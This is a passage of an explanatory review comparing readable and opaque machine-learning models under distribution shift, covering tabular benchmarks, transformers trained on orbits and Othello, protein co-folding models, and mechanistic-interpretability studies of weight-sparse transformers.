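For yes-or-no outcomes, EBM had a slight lead and a simple probability model called naive Bayes did poorly, but the other models' results overlapped so much that no property of the data reliably predicted which would do best. Someone who needs a readable classifier therefore has to try several. Optimal sparse trees took about a hundred times as long to train as ordinary trees, but were much smaller and had similar accuracy.

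### Tests with shifted data

Billa and colleagues also deliberately shifted the test data. For numerical outcomes, they hid one quarter of the range during training and then tested the models on it. A model might learn from all but the most expensive quarter of houses and then have to price the expensive ones. EBM, symbolic regression and an additive neural network still ranked highest. Decision trees and polynomial regression fell in the ranking, while LASSO held up better. A decision tree predicts the average outcome of the training rows on a branch, so it can't predict a price above the highest one in its training data. All these models are readable, so something other than readability must explain their different results under shift.

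For yes-or-no outcomes, the test set could contain up to twice the usual share of positive cases. This is a smaller shift than the move from hospital A to hospital B, where the share of ill patients fell tenfold. Artificial splits like these also leave out much of what changes in a real move, such as the scanner, the coding system or the decade, because the training and test rows come from the same dataset.

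Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, compared an additive model with LightGBM, an opaque model, under a harsher artificial shift. The additive model uses smooth curves for single columns and smooth surfaces for pairs. On 300 datasets without a shift, it ranked 11th of 29 methods for numerical outcomes and 7th of 32 for categories. For 40 of the datasets, all with numerical columns and outcomes, they then used a search program to find regions of the data that were hard to predict from the rest. They removed each region from the training data and tested both models on that region. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average outcome.

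The additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM on 18 of the 22 datasets in the final comparison. For predictions of concrete strength, for example, its R² fell by 0.19 and LightGBM's by 0.46. The average advantage was 0.25, but two datasets account for most of that, and the median was only 0.12. Dimitriadis and colleagues had excluded 13 datasets on which both models failed completely in the removed region.

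This is evidence that an additive model can be more robust than a leading opaque one, but the cause may be smoothness rather than readability. LightGBM's predictions change in steps, so it has little basis for predictions in a gap in the data, while a smooth curve continues across the gap. A smooth neural network might do just as well, but the comparison didn't include one. The additive model is also less readable than it looks from its formula, because with 20 columns it has 20 combined curves and 190 surfaces.

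Real shifts in data only modestly reduced the performance of the newest opaque models. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine of them, including TabPFN-3. In one test, the models predicted voter turnout in the southern United States after training on data from other parts of the country. In another, they predicted which children had high levels of lead in their blood, with training and test households at different poverty levels. A third used home-loan data in which the share of borrowers who repaid differed between training and test. The chance that a model ranked a random positive case above a random negative one fell by between 0.003 and 0.060, least for voting and most for lead. Models that did better on familiar data usually did better on shifted data too, but Loza and colleagues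 found no sign that foundation models are inherently robust. They didn't test any readable models, so it is unclear whether an EBM would have lost less.

Averages can also hide failures that exist before any shift. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) evaluates TabPFN-3.5 on data from three American states. The model's average score was about 80 within a state and 78 when applied to another state, but the score for its lowest-scoring group was only 67 within a state.

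### Whether people understand the simpler models better

Most of these comparisons assume that a short tree or a linear formula is easier to understand. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested this assumption with 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate. The education group's models predicted whether a student would fail, and the real-estate group's models predicted whether a house would sell for at least $645,000. Each participant used one readable model, either a linear regression or a decision tree, and one random forest. Some of the forests came with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each column contributed to a prediction.

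For each system, participants guessed its output for one case and named the column that most affected its output overall. On average, they did no better with the readable models and found those models more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree named the column at the top of the diagram as the most important, even though the instructions showed that it wasn't.

The study provides only limited evidence about understanding. All participants, including those given a random forest, saw a ranking of the columns by importance, which may have been enough to guess the output in a typical case. They also spent only about ten minutes on the whole survey and did each task once per system. Bell and colleagues conclude that people can understand what a system does without understanding how it works. The random forest is still opaque to someone who guesses its output correctly. The study did not test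 people on unusual cases or on finding mistakes in the model, where knowing how the model works should help most.

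## Experiments that test whether accurate predictors learn the underlying laws

To test whether an accurate predictor has learned the underlying laws, researchers can train an opaque system on data whose rules are known, such as planetary orbits or board games. Once they confirm that it predicts well, they check whether its behavior follows those rules or a substitute that works about as well on familiar data. Benchmarks on tabular data measure how well a model predicts but can't be used for this test, because nobody knows the exact rule behind outcomes such as house prices or voter turnout.

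### A network that predicts orbits

In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravitation, in which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance r between them:

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

Kepler's ellipses describe only orbits, while Newton's law of gravity also covers falling bodies and anything else with mass. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a neural network that predicts orbits had learned anything like Newton's law.

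A transformer with 109 million parameters was trained to predict the next positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The simulations recorded positions at intervals of a week or six months, which gave 20 billion tokens, the units in which a transformer reads data. On solar systems it had not seen, the transformer's R² was above 0.9999. Even a hundred steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousand times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

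Vafa and colleagues then *fine-tuned* the network, which means that they trained it further on a new task. The task was to predict the gravitational force on a planet from its orbit. For the planets of our own solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used symbolic regression to find a short formula that matched its predictions. They repeated the search on five random samples, which they called galaxies:

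| Sample | Formula recovered for F |
|---|---|
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

None of these formulas contains both masses, and three leave out the distance. They are probably not what the network calculates, because a search for short formulas returns the best one it finds even when none fits well. But they are good evidence that the predictions don't follow a single law.

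As a control, Vafa and colleagues gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a nearest-neighbour predictor as crude as the one for falling bodies. Symbolic regression on its predictions recovered Newton's law in all five samples. So the search method worked, and a very simple learner could do the task when given the right variables.

The control had an unfair advantage because a planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so the network could not work out that mass from the orbit. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the network two true forces from each test orbit, which left only the distance to vary. They also trained a second network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose paths depend on both masses. That network's formula was m₁/exp(r), which is still wrong, although the force it gives does weaken with distance.

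The same researchers ran a smaller test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's position at 450 times and the force at ten of those times, but wasn't told that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions for the other times were poor. Language models can recite Newton's law, so these models failed to recognize that it applied. This result is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

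### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity that depends on the masses, positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues wanted a test that covers many such quantities. Since the no-free-lunch theorem implies that every learning method has an inductive bias, they reasoned that the rules a network tends to learn from a few examples are evidence of what it picked up in earlier training. Their *inductive bias probe* has four steps:

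1. Choose a world model to test for. It assigns a *state* to every input. In a board game, the input is the list of moves so far and the state is the resulting board.
2. Invent many small tasks in which the correct answer depends only on the state, for example by labeling each board 0 or 1 at random.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each task. Vafa and colleagues used 100 tasks with 100 examples each.
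4. Compare the copies' predictions on other inputs.

For tasks with yes-or-no answers, the comparison gives two scores. The score for *respecting state* is high if inputs with the same state get the same prediction. The score for *distinguishing state* is high if inputs with different states tend to get different predictions. On both, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. Both are needed because a network that gave every input the same answer would respect state perfectly without distinguishing between any states.

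Suppose a piece starts on the first of five squares in a row, and each move takes it one square left or right or leaves it in place. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end on the second square. If a task gives that square the label 1 and a network learns this from the first sequence, it should also predict 1 for the second, but a network that responds to the list of moves instead of the position might not.

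For orbits, the state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and each task was to predict a weighted sum of these numbers. Vafa and colleagues compared the transformer with a simple model that received the state directly. The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

### Rows of squares and Othello

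Vafa and colleagues also trained five kinds of network on sequences of moves along a row of squares and on 20 million games of Othello, in which two players place pieces on an 8-by-8 board. The networks had to predict the next move. With five squares, their top prediction was always legal, and in Othello it was legal at least 99% of the time. Their probe scores were much less impressive:

| Network | Five squares: respects state | Five squares: distinguishes state | Othello: respects state | Othello: distinguishes state |
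|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Scores were high for a row of two squares and fell as the row got longer. In Othello, every network trained on games was worse at distinguishing boards than an untrained copy. Training lowered the transformer's score from 0.84 to 0.62.

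The likely reason is that different Othello boards can allow the same next moves, and a network that only has to predict the next move can treat such boards as equivalent. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed boards were often wrong but still allowed exactly the right moves. The probe scores also fit this explanation, since the transformer scored 0.63 at distinguishing boards with different legal moves and only 0.46 when the legal moves were the same. These results agree with the theorem of Richens, Abel and colleagues that agents that optimize only for the next step don't need a complete world model.

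To test whether a poor score matters in practice, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on three new questions about the board: which color has more pieces, whether black has more in the top or bottom half, and whether black has more along the edges. They divided the first Othello score by one minus the second and reported that this ratio's correlation with accuracy was 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 on the three questions, respectively. They concluded that networks with better probe scores transfer better.

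However, they published these correlations without a plus or minus sign. Recalculating them from the published scores of all ten networks, five trained on games and five untrained, gives negative correlations of almost exactly the same size. Networks with a higher ratio tended to do worse, partly because one untrained network had an extreme ratio and very low accuracy. The score for respecting state alone correlates positively with accuracy, at between about 0.5 and 0.8. Training on games also improved every network's accuracy on every question, and raised the transformer's from 75% to 96% on the first question. An incomplete representation of the board was therefore still useful for new tasks, and the evidence that the probe predicts transfer is weak.

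### From ellipses to forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit network failed because of how Vafa and colleagues set it up. Liu's team made three changes to the setup.

The first concerns how the network reads positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. To an untrained network these tokens are unrelated symbols, so it has to learn from data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network with a *linear probe*, which looks for a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers that matches a known quantity. The best match to the true coordinates had an R² of 0.86, which is too imprecise for calculating the distances that the inverse-square law depends on. Using fewer bins helped more than enlarging the network, and entering the coordinates as ordinary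 numbers removed the problem.

Vafa and colleagues had found that ordinary numbers worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues traced this to small errors that accumulate from step to step until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. As their second change, they added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins at every training set size.

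The third change was to limit how many past positions the network could see. Under Newton's laws, two are enough for a good short-term prediction if the star's mass is known:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A planet moves on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where the star's pull at that distance is 1, and the time step is 0.2. The planet is now at (1, 0) and was at (0.9801, −0.1987) one step ago. Without gravity it would continue in a straight line to (1.0199, 0.1987). The acceleration of (−1, 0) changes the predicted position to (0.9799, 0.1987), close to the true position of (0.9801, 0.1987).

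When the network had only two positions as input, a linear probe recovered the force from its activations with an R² of 0.999. When it had 100, the R² for force was about 0.9, but the probe recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of 0.998. So the same kind of network represented an orbit by its forces or its shape, depending on how many past positions it had as input.

These results show that transformers can learn to represent forces without having the law of gravity built in. Smooth coordinates, noisy training and a short memory are general assumptions that would suit many physical systems. But Liu and colleagues chose a memory of two positions because they knew that Newton's equations need no more, and they looked for forces because they knew that forces matter. The networks with a longer memory predicted better, so researchers who didn't know the law and kept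 the best predictor would have ended up with a network that represents orbits as ellipses rather than one that represents forces.

The force result of 0.999 is also less surprising than it seems. With two positions as input, the acceleration is the correction the network must add to a straight-line prediction, so any accurate network of this type must calculate something close to it. Every planet in Liu and colleagues' data also orbits the same star. Two positions give a planet's location and velocity but not the star's mass, so this network couldn't have predicted Vafa and colleagues' orbits, where the stars ranged from 0.5 to 5 solar masses. A network given three positions might be able to predict them.

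Liu and colleagues also didn't repeat the inductive bias probe, which Vafa and colleagues used to test whether a network uses information about forces on new tasks. They show only that the information is present. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network based on forces would work better in unfamiliar situations, which is plausible for some changes. For example, if a second star passed by, the planet's path would no longer be an ellipse, but someone who had the force law could add the second star's pull to the first star's.

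### Recovering the law from real planets

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues had already obtained the explicit law from a neural network, using NASA's data on the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. They built in more known physics than Liu and colleagues did. Their network calculates an interaction for each pair of the 31 bodies, which by design is equal and opposite for the two, as Newton's third law requires. It then adds up the interactions on each body and divides the total by a constant it learns for that body. Under Newton's second law, acceleration is force divided by mass, so the interaction has to act as a force and the constant as a mass.

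Lemos and colleagues trained a neural network on 30 years of orbits, then applied symbolic regression to the part of the network that calculates interactions. The best of more than 100 million candidate formulas was Newton's law of gravitation. When they replaced that part of the network with the formula and estimated the masses again, the average error fell from 9.1% to 1.6%.

The formula also predicted the next three years of orbits better than the network it came from. A short formula can't reproduce all of a network's small errors. Lemos and colleagues add that the formula should work at any scale, even for galaxies, while the network is accurate only for inputs that resemble its training data.

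Here the opaque system was a temporary tool for finding one that people could understand. It needed built-in assumptions, as did de Silva and colleagues' algorithm, which had to use the same kind of equation for every ball. Lemos and colleagues say it succeeded only because they had assumed that Newton's second and third laws hold and that no direction in space is special. The network only had to find how the force depends on mass and distance, which is a much smaller task than discovering mechanics from nothing.

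### Altering a protein's binding site

The forces between molecules are also well known, but an exact calculation for thousands of atoms is far too slow. Drug designers need to know how a small molecule fits into a pocket on a protein, called the *binding site*. *Docking* programs such as AutoDock Vina try many positions for the molecule and score each one with a simplified formula for the physical forces. *Co-folding models* such as AlphaFold 3 are neural networks trained on experimental structures. They predict the protein's shape and the molecule's position together, using the protein's amino acid sequence and the molecule's chemical structure.

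Co-folding models are usually more accurate than docking programs such as Vina. A common standard counts a prediction as correct if it is within 2 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of the true position. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) cites a benchmark on which Vina was correct about 60% of the time and AlphaFold 3 over 93%, when both were given the location of the binding site.

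Masters and colleagues tested whether this accuracy comes from physics by changing a protein in ways that should push out the molecule bound to it. They began with ATP, a negatively charged molecule that carries energy in cells, bound to the protein CDK2. They made three versions of CDK2, each with different replacements for the 11 amino acids that touch ATP, and ran four co-folding models on each version. To find out what should happen, they used *funnel metadynamics*, a physical simulation that drives a molecule in and out of a pocket and estimates how much of the time it would stay bound.

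| Binding site of CDK2 | Simulated chance that ATP is bound |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 61% |
| All 11 replaced with glycine, the smallest amino acid | 42% |
| All 11 replaced with phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket | 0% |
| Each replaced with an amino acid of very different size and polarity | 0% |

All four models left ATP in place after the change to glycine. Masters and colleagues count this as a failure, but their simulation suggests that ATP would still bind fairly often, so the result is weak evidence against the models. The other two changes are better tests. With phenylalanine, two models kept ATP entirely inside the pocket and the other two kept it nearby. With dissimilar amino acids, the models still placed ATP in the original site. Several of these predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

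The models' training data included CDK2 with ATP. Masters and colleagues repeated the test on a protein and drug it didn't include, and three of the four models again kept the drug in almost the same position. The fourth had placed the drug wrongly even in the unaltered protein.

Masters and colleagues then altered the binding sites of 285 proteins and ran AlphaFold 3 on each. Whichever change they made, more than half of the molecules that AlphaFold 3 had originally placed correctly stayed where they were. Among its high-confidence predictions, 78% of positions were correct for the unaltered proteins, and 42% to 52% were still the same after a change. So AlphaFold 3 responds to the binding site, but much too weakly. The exact size of the failure is uncertain because some of the 285 molecules might really have stayed bound, and the team ran simulations for only a few hand-picked cases.

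They also altered the molecules. First, they added methyl groups to glucose to block its bonds to the protein. In simulations, the chance of binding fell from 91% to 81% after one addition and to 6% after two. Chai-1 moved the glucose out of the pocket immediately, AlphaFold 3 moved it gradually, and Boltz-1 was the slowest to move it. They then replaced ATP's negative tail with positively charged groups. In simulations, the altered molecule did not bind in the original position at any positive charge. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved it partly out of the pocket only at a charge of +3, and the other two models' predictions hardly changed.

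Masters and colleagues suggest a cause. Most co-folding models begin by looking up related proteins, and this search usually finds the same ones even after 11 amino acids out of hundreds are changed. Much of the model's input is therefore the same whether the binding site is intact or destroyed. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* describes a similar problem in predictions of a protein's own shape.

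### Accuracy on unfamiliar complexes

Alterations like these are artificial, and a drug designer might never need them. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, Runs N' Poses, from 2,600 real structures of proteins bound to small molecules, all published after the training cutoff of four co-folding models. For each one, they found the most similar structure in the training data, comparing the molecule, its position and the pocket it sits in.

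All four models were right less often on cases that were less similar to the training data. They usually found the correct pocket but made mistakes in how the molecule sits inside it. They did better on molecules that appear in the training data with many different proteins, so the errors are probably due partly to a shortage of varied examples.

Accuracy still fell with distance from the training data in two improved models. Boltz-2 had two more years of training data than its predecessor, which made more of the test cases familiar but did not help with the unfamiliar ones. Boltz-1x adds physical constraints while it generates a structure. This fixed most of the molecules with the wrong handedness and most of the overlapping atoms, but not the decline in accuracy.

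Results from a single protein look more favorable. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) compared AI predictions with unpublished structures of molecules bound to Mac1, a part of the virus that causes COVID-19. Of the 489 structures clear enough to use, AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 each predicted about 70% correctly, and Boltz-2 predicted 53%. AlphaFold 3 did about as well on molecules unlike any in its training data as on more familiar ones.

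These findings can be reconciled. Kim and colleagues compared molecules by their chemical structure, while Škrinjar and colleagues also compared how they sit in the protein's pocket. A chemically new molecule can still attach to the protein in a familiar way, and the Mac1 molecules share several standard contacts. The protein was familiar too, since public databases already held up to 326 of the group's earlier Mac1 molecules. AlphaFold 3 did badly where the protein had to change shape. It predicted none of the 20 cases in which a loop of the protein opens by about 8 ångströms to make room for the molecule.

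### Physics-based methods on the same problems

On Mac1, the docking program DOCK3.7 was correct only 40% of the time, even though it had an experimental structure of the protein and the co-folding models had only the sequence. *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein-ligand docking* (2024) also finds that co-folding models generally outperform conventional docking but have trouble with new binding positions. Knowing how DOCK3.7 works doesn't make its physics accurate. It keeps the protein rigid and reduces the forces to a quick score so that it can process enormous numbers of molecules.

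Docking scores did better than AlphaFold 3's confidence at a different task, separating real binders from false alarms. Kim and colleagues compared the two on hundreds of molecules that docking had selected for three other proteins and that chemists had then tested in the laboratory. The errors of the two approaches were largely independent, so Kim and colleagues suggest combining them. Combinations don't always help, though. *PoseX* (2025) compares predictions before and after a physical model of the forces adjusts them. For the neural network SurfDock, the adjustment raised the share passing a check on the contacts between protein and molecule from 67% to 75% on one set of proteins, but lowered it from 78% to 71% on another.

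*Free energy perturbation* is a slower and more rigorous physical method. It simulates gradually changing one molecule into another and calculates the difference in how strongly the two bind. Funnel metadynamics, which exposed the failures on CDK2, is also a free-energy method. Both methods calculate the effect of adding a charge to a molecule or filling a pocket, so they can handle such changes without examples. Kim and colleagues mention reports that Boltz-2 predicts binding strength as well as free energy perturbation does. On Mac1, its predictions correlated more strongly with measured potency than those of any other method they tried, but they didn't run free energy perturbation.

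A free-energy calculation needs a starting structure, so it can also depend on a co-folding model. If the model puts the drug in the wrong position, the calculation starts from an error. *Integrating Machine Learning into Free Energy Perturbation Workflows* describes co-folding models as still unreliable for new targets and for proteins that have to change shape substantially.

Newer co-folding models score better overall but show little sign of having solved this problem. *We Still Haven't Found What We're Looking For*, a blog post about Pearl and OpenFold3-preview, reports that both still perform poorly on the parts of Runs N' Poses that differ most from their training data. Progress there is also hard to measure. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) could compare four models on only 83 protein-molecule combinations in the least familiar group, so a success rate of 50% has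 a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

*What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about one of these models, Boltz-2. Real proteins move between several shapes and spend a certain share of their time in each. Hasyim developed a way to sample the shapes Boltz-2 can generate, even very rare ones, and to estimate how often it would generate them. The results could be compared with experiments and calculated energies.

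Boltz-2 usually predicted a protein's main shape correctly but was far off on how often the protein takes each shape. Chignolin, a tiny artificial protein, is unfolded about 45% of the time in experiments, but Boltz-2 would generate an unfolded version 0.0025% of the time. For the bacterial protein EF-Tu bound to the molecule GDP, it generated a closed shape far more often than an open one, although the experimental structure is open.

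Other results are hard to explain by memorization alone. EF-Tu has a closed and an open shape when no molecule is bound to it, and both are in Boltz-2's training data. Boltz-2 also generated a half-open shape that is not in the data. One standard model of the physical forces has an energy minimum at that shape, which suggests that it could be real. A second force model shows no clear minimum there. Hasyim concludes that Boltz-2 has learned some physics and also memorized structures.

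## Experiments on reading the internals of neural networks

The experiments on orbits and proteins tested networks mainly by changing the inputs or the task and checking the predictions. Mechanistic interpretability studies the computation inside a network. If researchers could work out that computation, they might be able to foresee the network's behavior in conditions that no test has covered. So far they have worked out the computation in very small networks and in small parts of larger ones. This requires computing power, labor and a loss of accuracy, and its benefits are easier to demonstrate on toy problems than in practice.

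### Networks with most connections removed

A transformer is hard to read partly because each of its *neurons*, units that output a single number, connects to many other parts and usually responds to several unrelated things. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most connections have a weight of zero, which has the same effect as removing them. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They kept progressively fewer over the first half of training, until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models.

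The models learned to predict the next token of Python code. To see how the models did this, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest *circuit*, a set of parts that can do the task on its own. The search program froze every part outside the circuit at its average value, and removed as many parts as it could while the circuit still gave the right answer a probability of about 86%. As a check, they also froze the circuit and left everything else running, which badly damaged performance on the task.

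The circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary *dense* models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 parts and 9 connections, and it works as follows:

1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an *attention head*, a component that moves information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark. It copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text.
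3. The sign of the copied value decides which mark the model predicts.

Another circuit determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold. Gao and colleagues used this mechanism to predict, before seeing any such failure, that the model would make mistakes on unusually long lists, because extra tokens lower the average. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with 2 opening brackets among 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. If the list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model closes only one. The full model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

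### The price of a readable circuit

Gao and colleagues measured capability by how well a model predicts code, and interpretability by the average number of connections in its circuits. For a model of fixed total size, keeping fewer nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Increasing the total size while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both capability and interpretability, probably because training could choose from more possible connections while each neuron had fewer nonzero ones.

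The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar capability. Graphics chips multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, so zeros scattered among the weights save little work. Gao and colleagues expect better software and training methods to narrow the gap but not close it. They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they conclude that the method can't produce an interpretable model at the frontier of AI. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao writes that having to train a special model is a downside, which the team accepted because the resulting circuits were so clean.

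Reading each of three circuits also took about a day of a researcher's work, even though the team had chosen them because they looked simple. The explanations cover a small part of the model. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the explanation leaves out most of them.

Sparse models could also be used to explain existing dense models, which would require less computing. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with *bridges* that translate the internal numbers of each into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to predict the other mark. A similar experiment with colons and line breaks had a weaker effect, and the team describes both experiments as preliminary.

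### Circuits that misdescribe the model

A small circuit that performs a task well may still not work the way the whole model does. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar sparse models on children's stories and confirmed that they usually have smaller circuits than dense ones. He then gave the program that searches for circuits a nonsense task, completing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. It found a circuit of about 30 parts that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 parts for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she". The search can therefore assemble a circuit for something the model never learned to do.

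Drori also tested how circuits behave on new inputs. In sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the model has to continue with "him" for Leo. The search for circuits used only sentences in which the two names had opposite genders. A circuit can succeed on these by using either the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model was right on 89% of such sentences and on 81% of sentences with two names of the same gender, so it must mostly use the first name. Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs found a circuit that did well on the opposite-gender sentences. Many of those circuits got almost all the same-gender sentences wrong, so anyone relying on them would have wrongly expected the full model to fail on those sentences too.

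These results are evidence against the search method, but they don't show whether sparse training itself is useful. Drori's searches also set the removed parts to zero because that gave smaller circuits, though he suspects that setting them to their average would have been more faithful. Gao and colleagues used averages, and their prediction about long lists came true in the full model, which is better evidence for a circuit than its small size. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes the same kind of error in a popular tool for tracing circuits in ordinary models. In a toy network whose true mechanism was known, the tool replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps, which matched the network's behavior but misrepresented how the network produced it.

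### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit explains one task, but a weight in it may have other roles elsewhere. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked whether a single weight has a simple description that holds across all the text a model handles. They set the weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short programs, each a guess about when the weight matters. One successful program picks out the words "import" and "from" in Python code.

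To test a program, they switched the weight off and then restored it only where the program applied. This had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance. Restoring the weight everywhere else had to recover no more than 25%, and the program could apply to at most half of the text. The second and third conditions exclude descriptions that succeed by being too broad. The best program for each weight then had to pass on text that had played no part in choosing it:

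| Model | Nonzero weights that passed on one new sample | Passed reliably across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, and its advantage grows as the test gets stricter. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models passed reliably, but most nonzero weights had no reliable description, even in the most readable model. The true share of weights that can be described may be higher, since the programs could refer only to nearby tokens and not to meaning. Passing the test shows when a weight matters, but not what it does. The new samples came from the same kind of text as the old ones, so the experiment provides no evidence about distribution shift.

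### Language models built to be readable

Limiting how many neurons are active at once restricts a network less than removing connections does. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active for any token. They measured readability by having a language model describe what the passages that activate a neuron have in common, then use that description to guess which other passages would activate it. The guesses were right 87% of the time for the sparse model and 61% for a dense model that predicted text equally well, compared with 50% for random guessing. One neuron responds to words for loud noises, for example, and another to the moral at the end of a story.

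Korznikov and colleagues estimate that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires about 2.3 times as many neurons in total to keep the same performance. Matching the fully dense model took eight times as many neurons per layer. Limiting active neurons still adds far less overhead than removing connections, though each neuron can then have as many connections as in a dense model.

The largest attempt is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs, described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). An automatic system first labeled more than a trillion tokens of training text with about 33,000 concepts. The model has to pass its results through a layer that represents these concepts, plus a channel for whatever they don't cover. The score for each possible next word is then an exact sum of contributions.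 A user can see which concepts raised a word's score, and can strengthen or weaken a concept without retraining the model.

In Madsen and colleagues' experiments, adding the concept layer caused a small loss of performance that stayed constant as they increased the computing power a thousandfold. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark scores of similar open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. These are the company's own results, but they are good evidence that a concept layer need not severely weaken a language model. But the layer makes only the last stage readable. It comes after the main transformer, so a user can see that a concept contributed to a word but not how the network calculated that the concept was relevant. By the definition used for falling bodies and weather models, most of Steerling-8B is still opaque.

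### Predicting which rule a network will follow

The value of such understanding for reliability depends on whether it predicts behavior on unfamiliar inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested this directly with 270 small transformers that classified strings of brackets as true or false. Half of the training strings were properly nested and had the label "true", such as "(())". The other half had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets and had the label "false", such as "())". Two rules fit this data perfectly:

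- *Equal count*: a string is true if it has as many opening as closing brackets.
- *Nested*: a string is true if, in addition, no closing bracket comes before the opening bracket it belongs to.

The rules give different results for strings such as "())(", which has two brackets of each kind in the wrong order. Li and colleagues left all such strings out of the training data and used 1,000 of them as an out-of-distribution test.

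The models differed in number of layers, number of attention heads and *weight decay*, a setting that pushes weights toward zero during training. For each combination of settings, the team trained 15 copies with different random starting values and orders of the training data. All 270 models got at least 99% of familiar strings right. On the new strings, 66 models always answered "true", as the equal-count rule requires, and 28 answered "false" at least 90% of the time, as the nested rule requires. Another 18 answered "true" whenever the first bracket was an opening one, a crude rule that none of them followed on familiar strings. In some cases, changing only the random seed shifted the share of "false" answers by more than 90 percentage points, an extreme example of underspecification.

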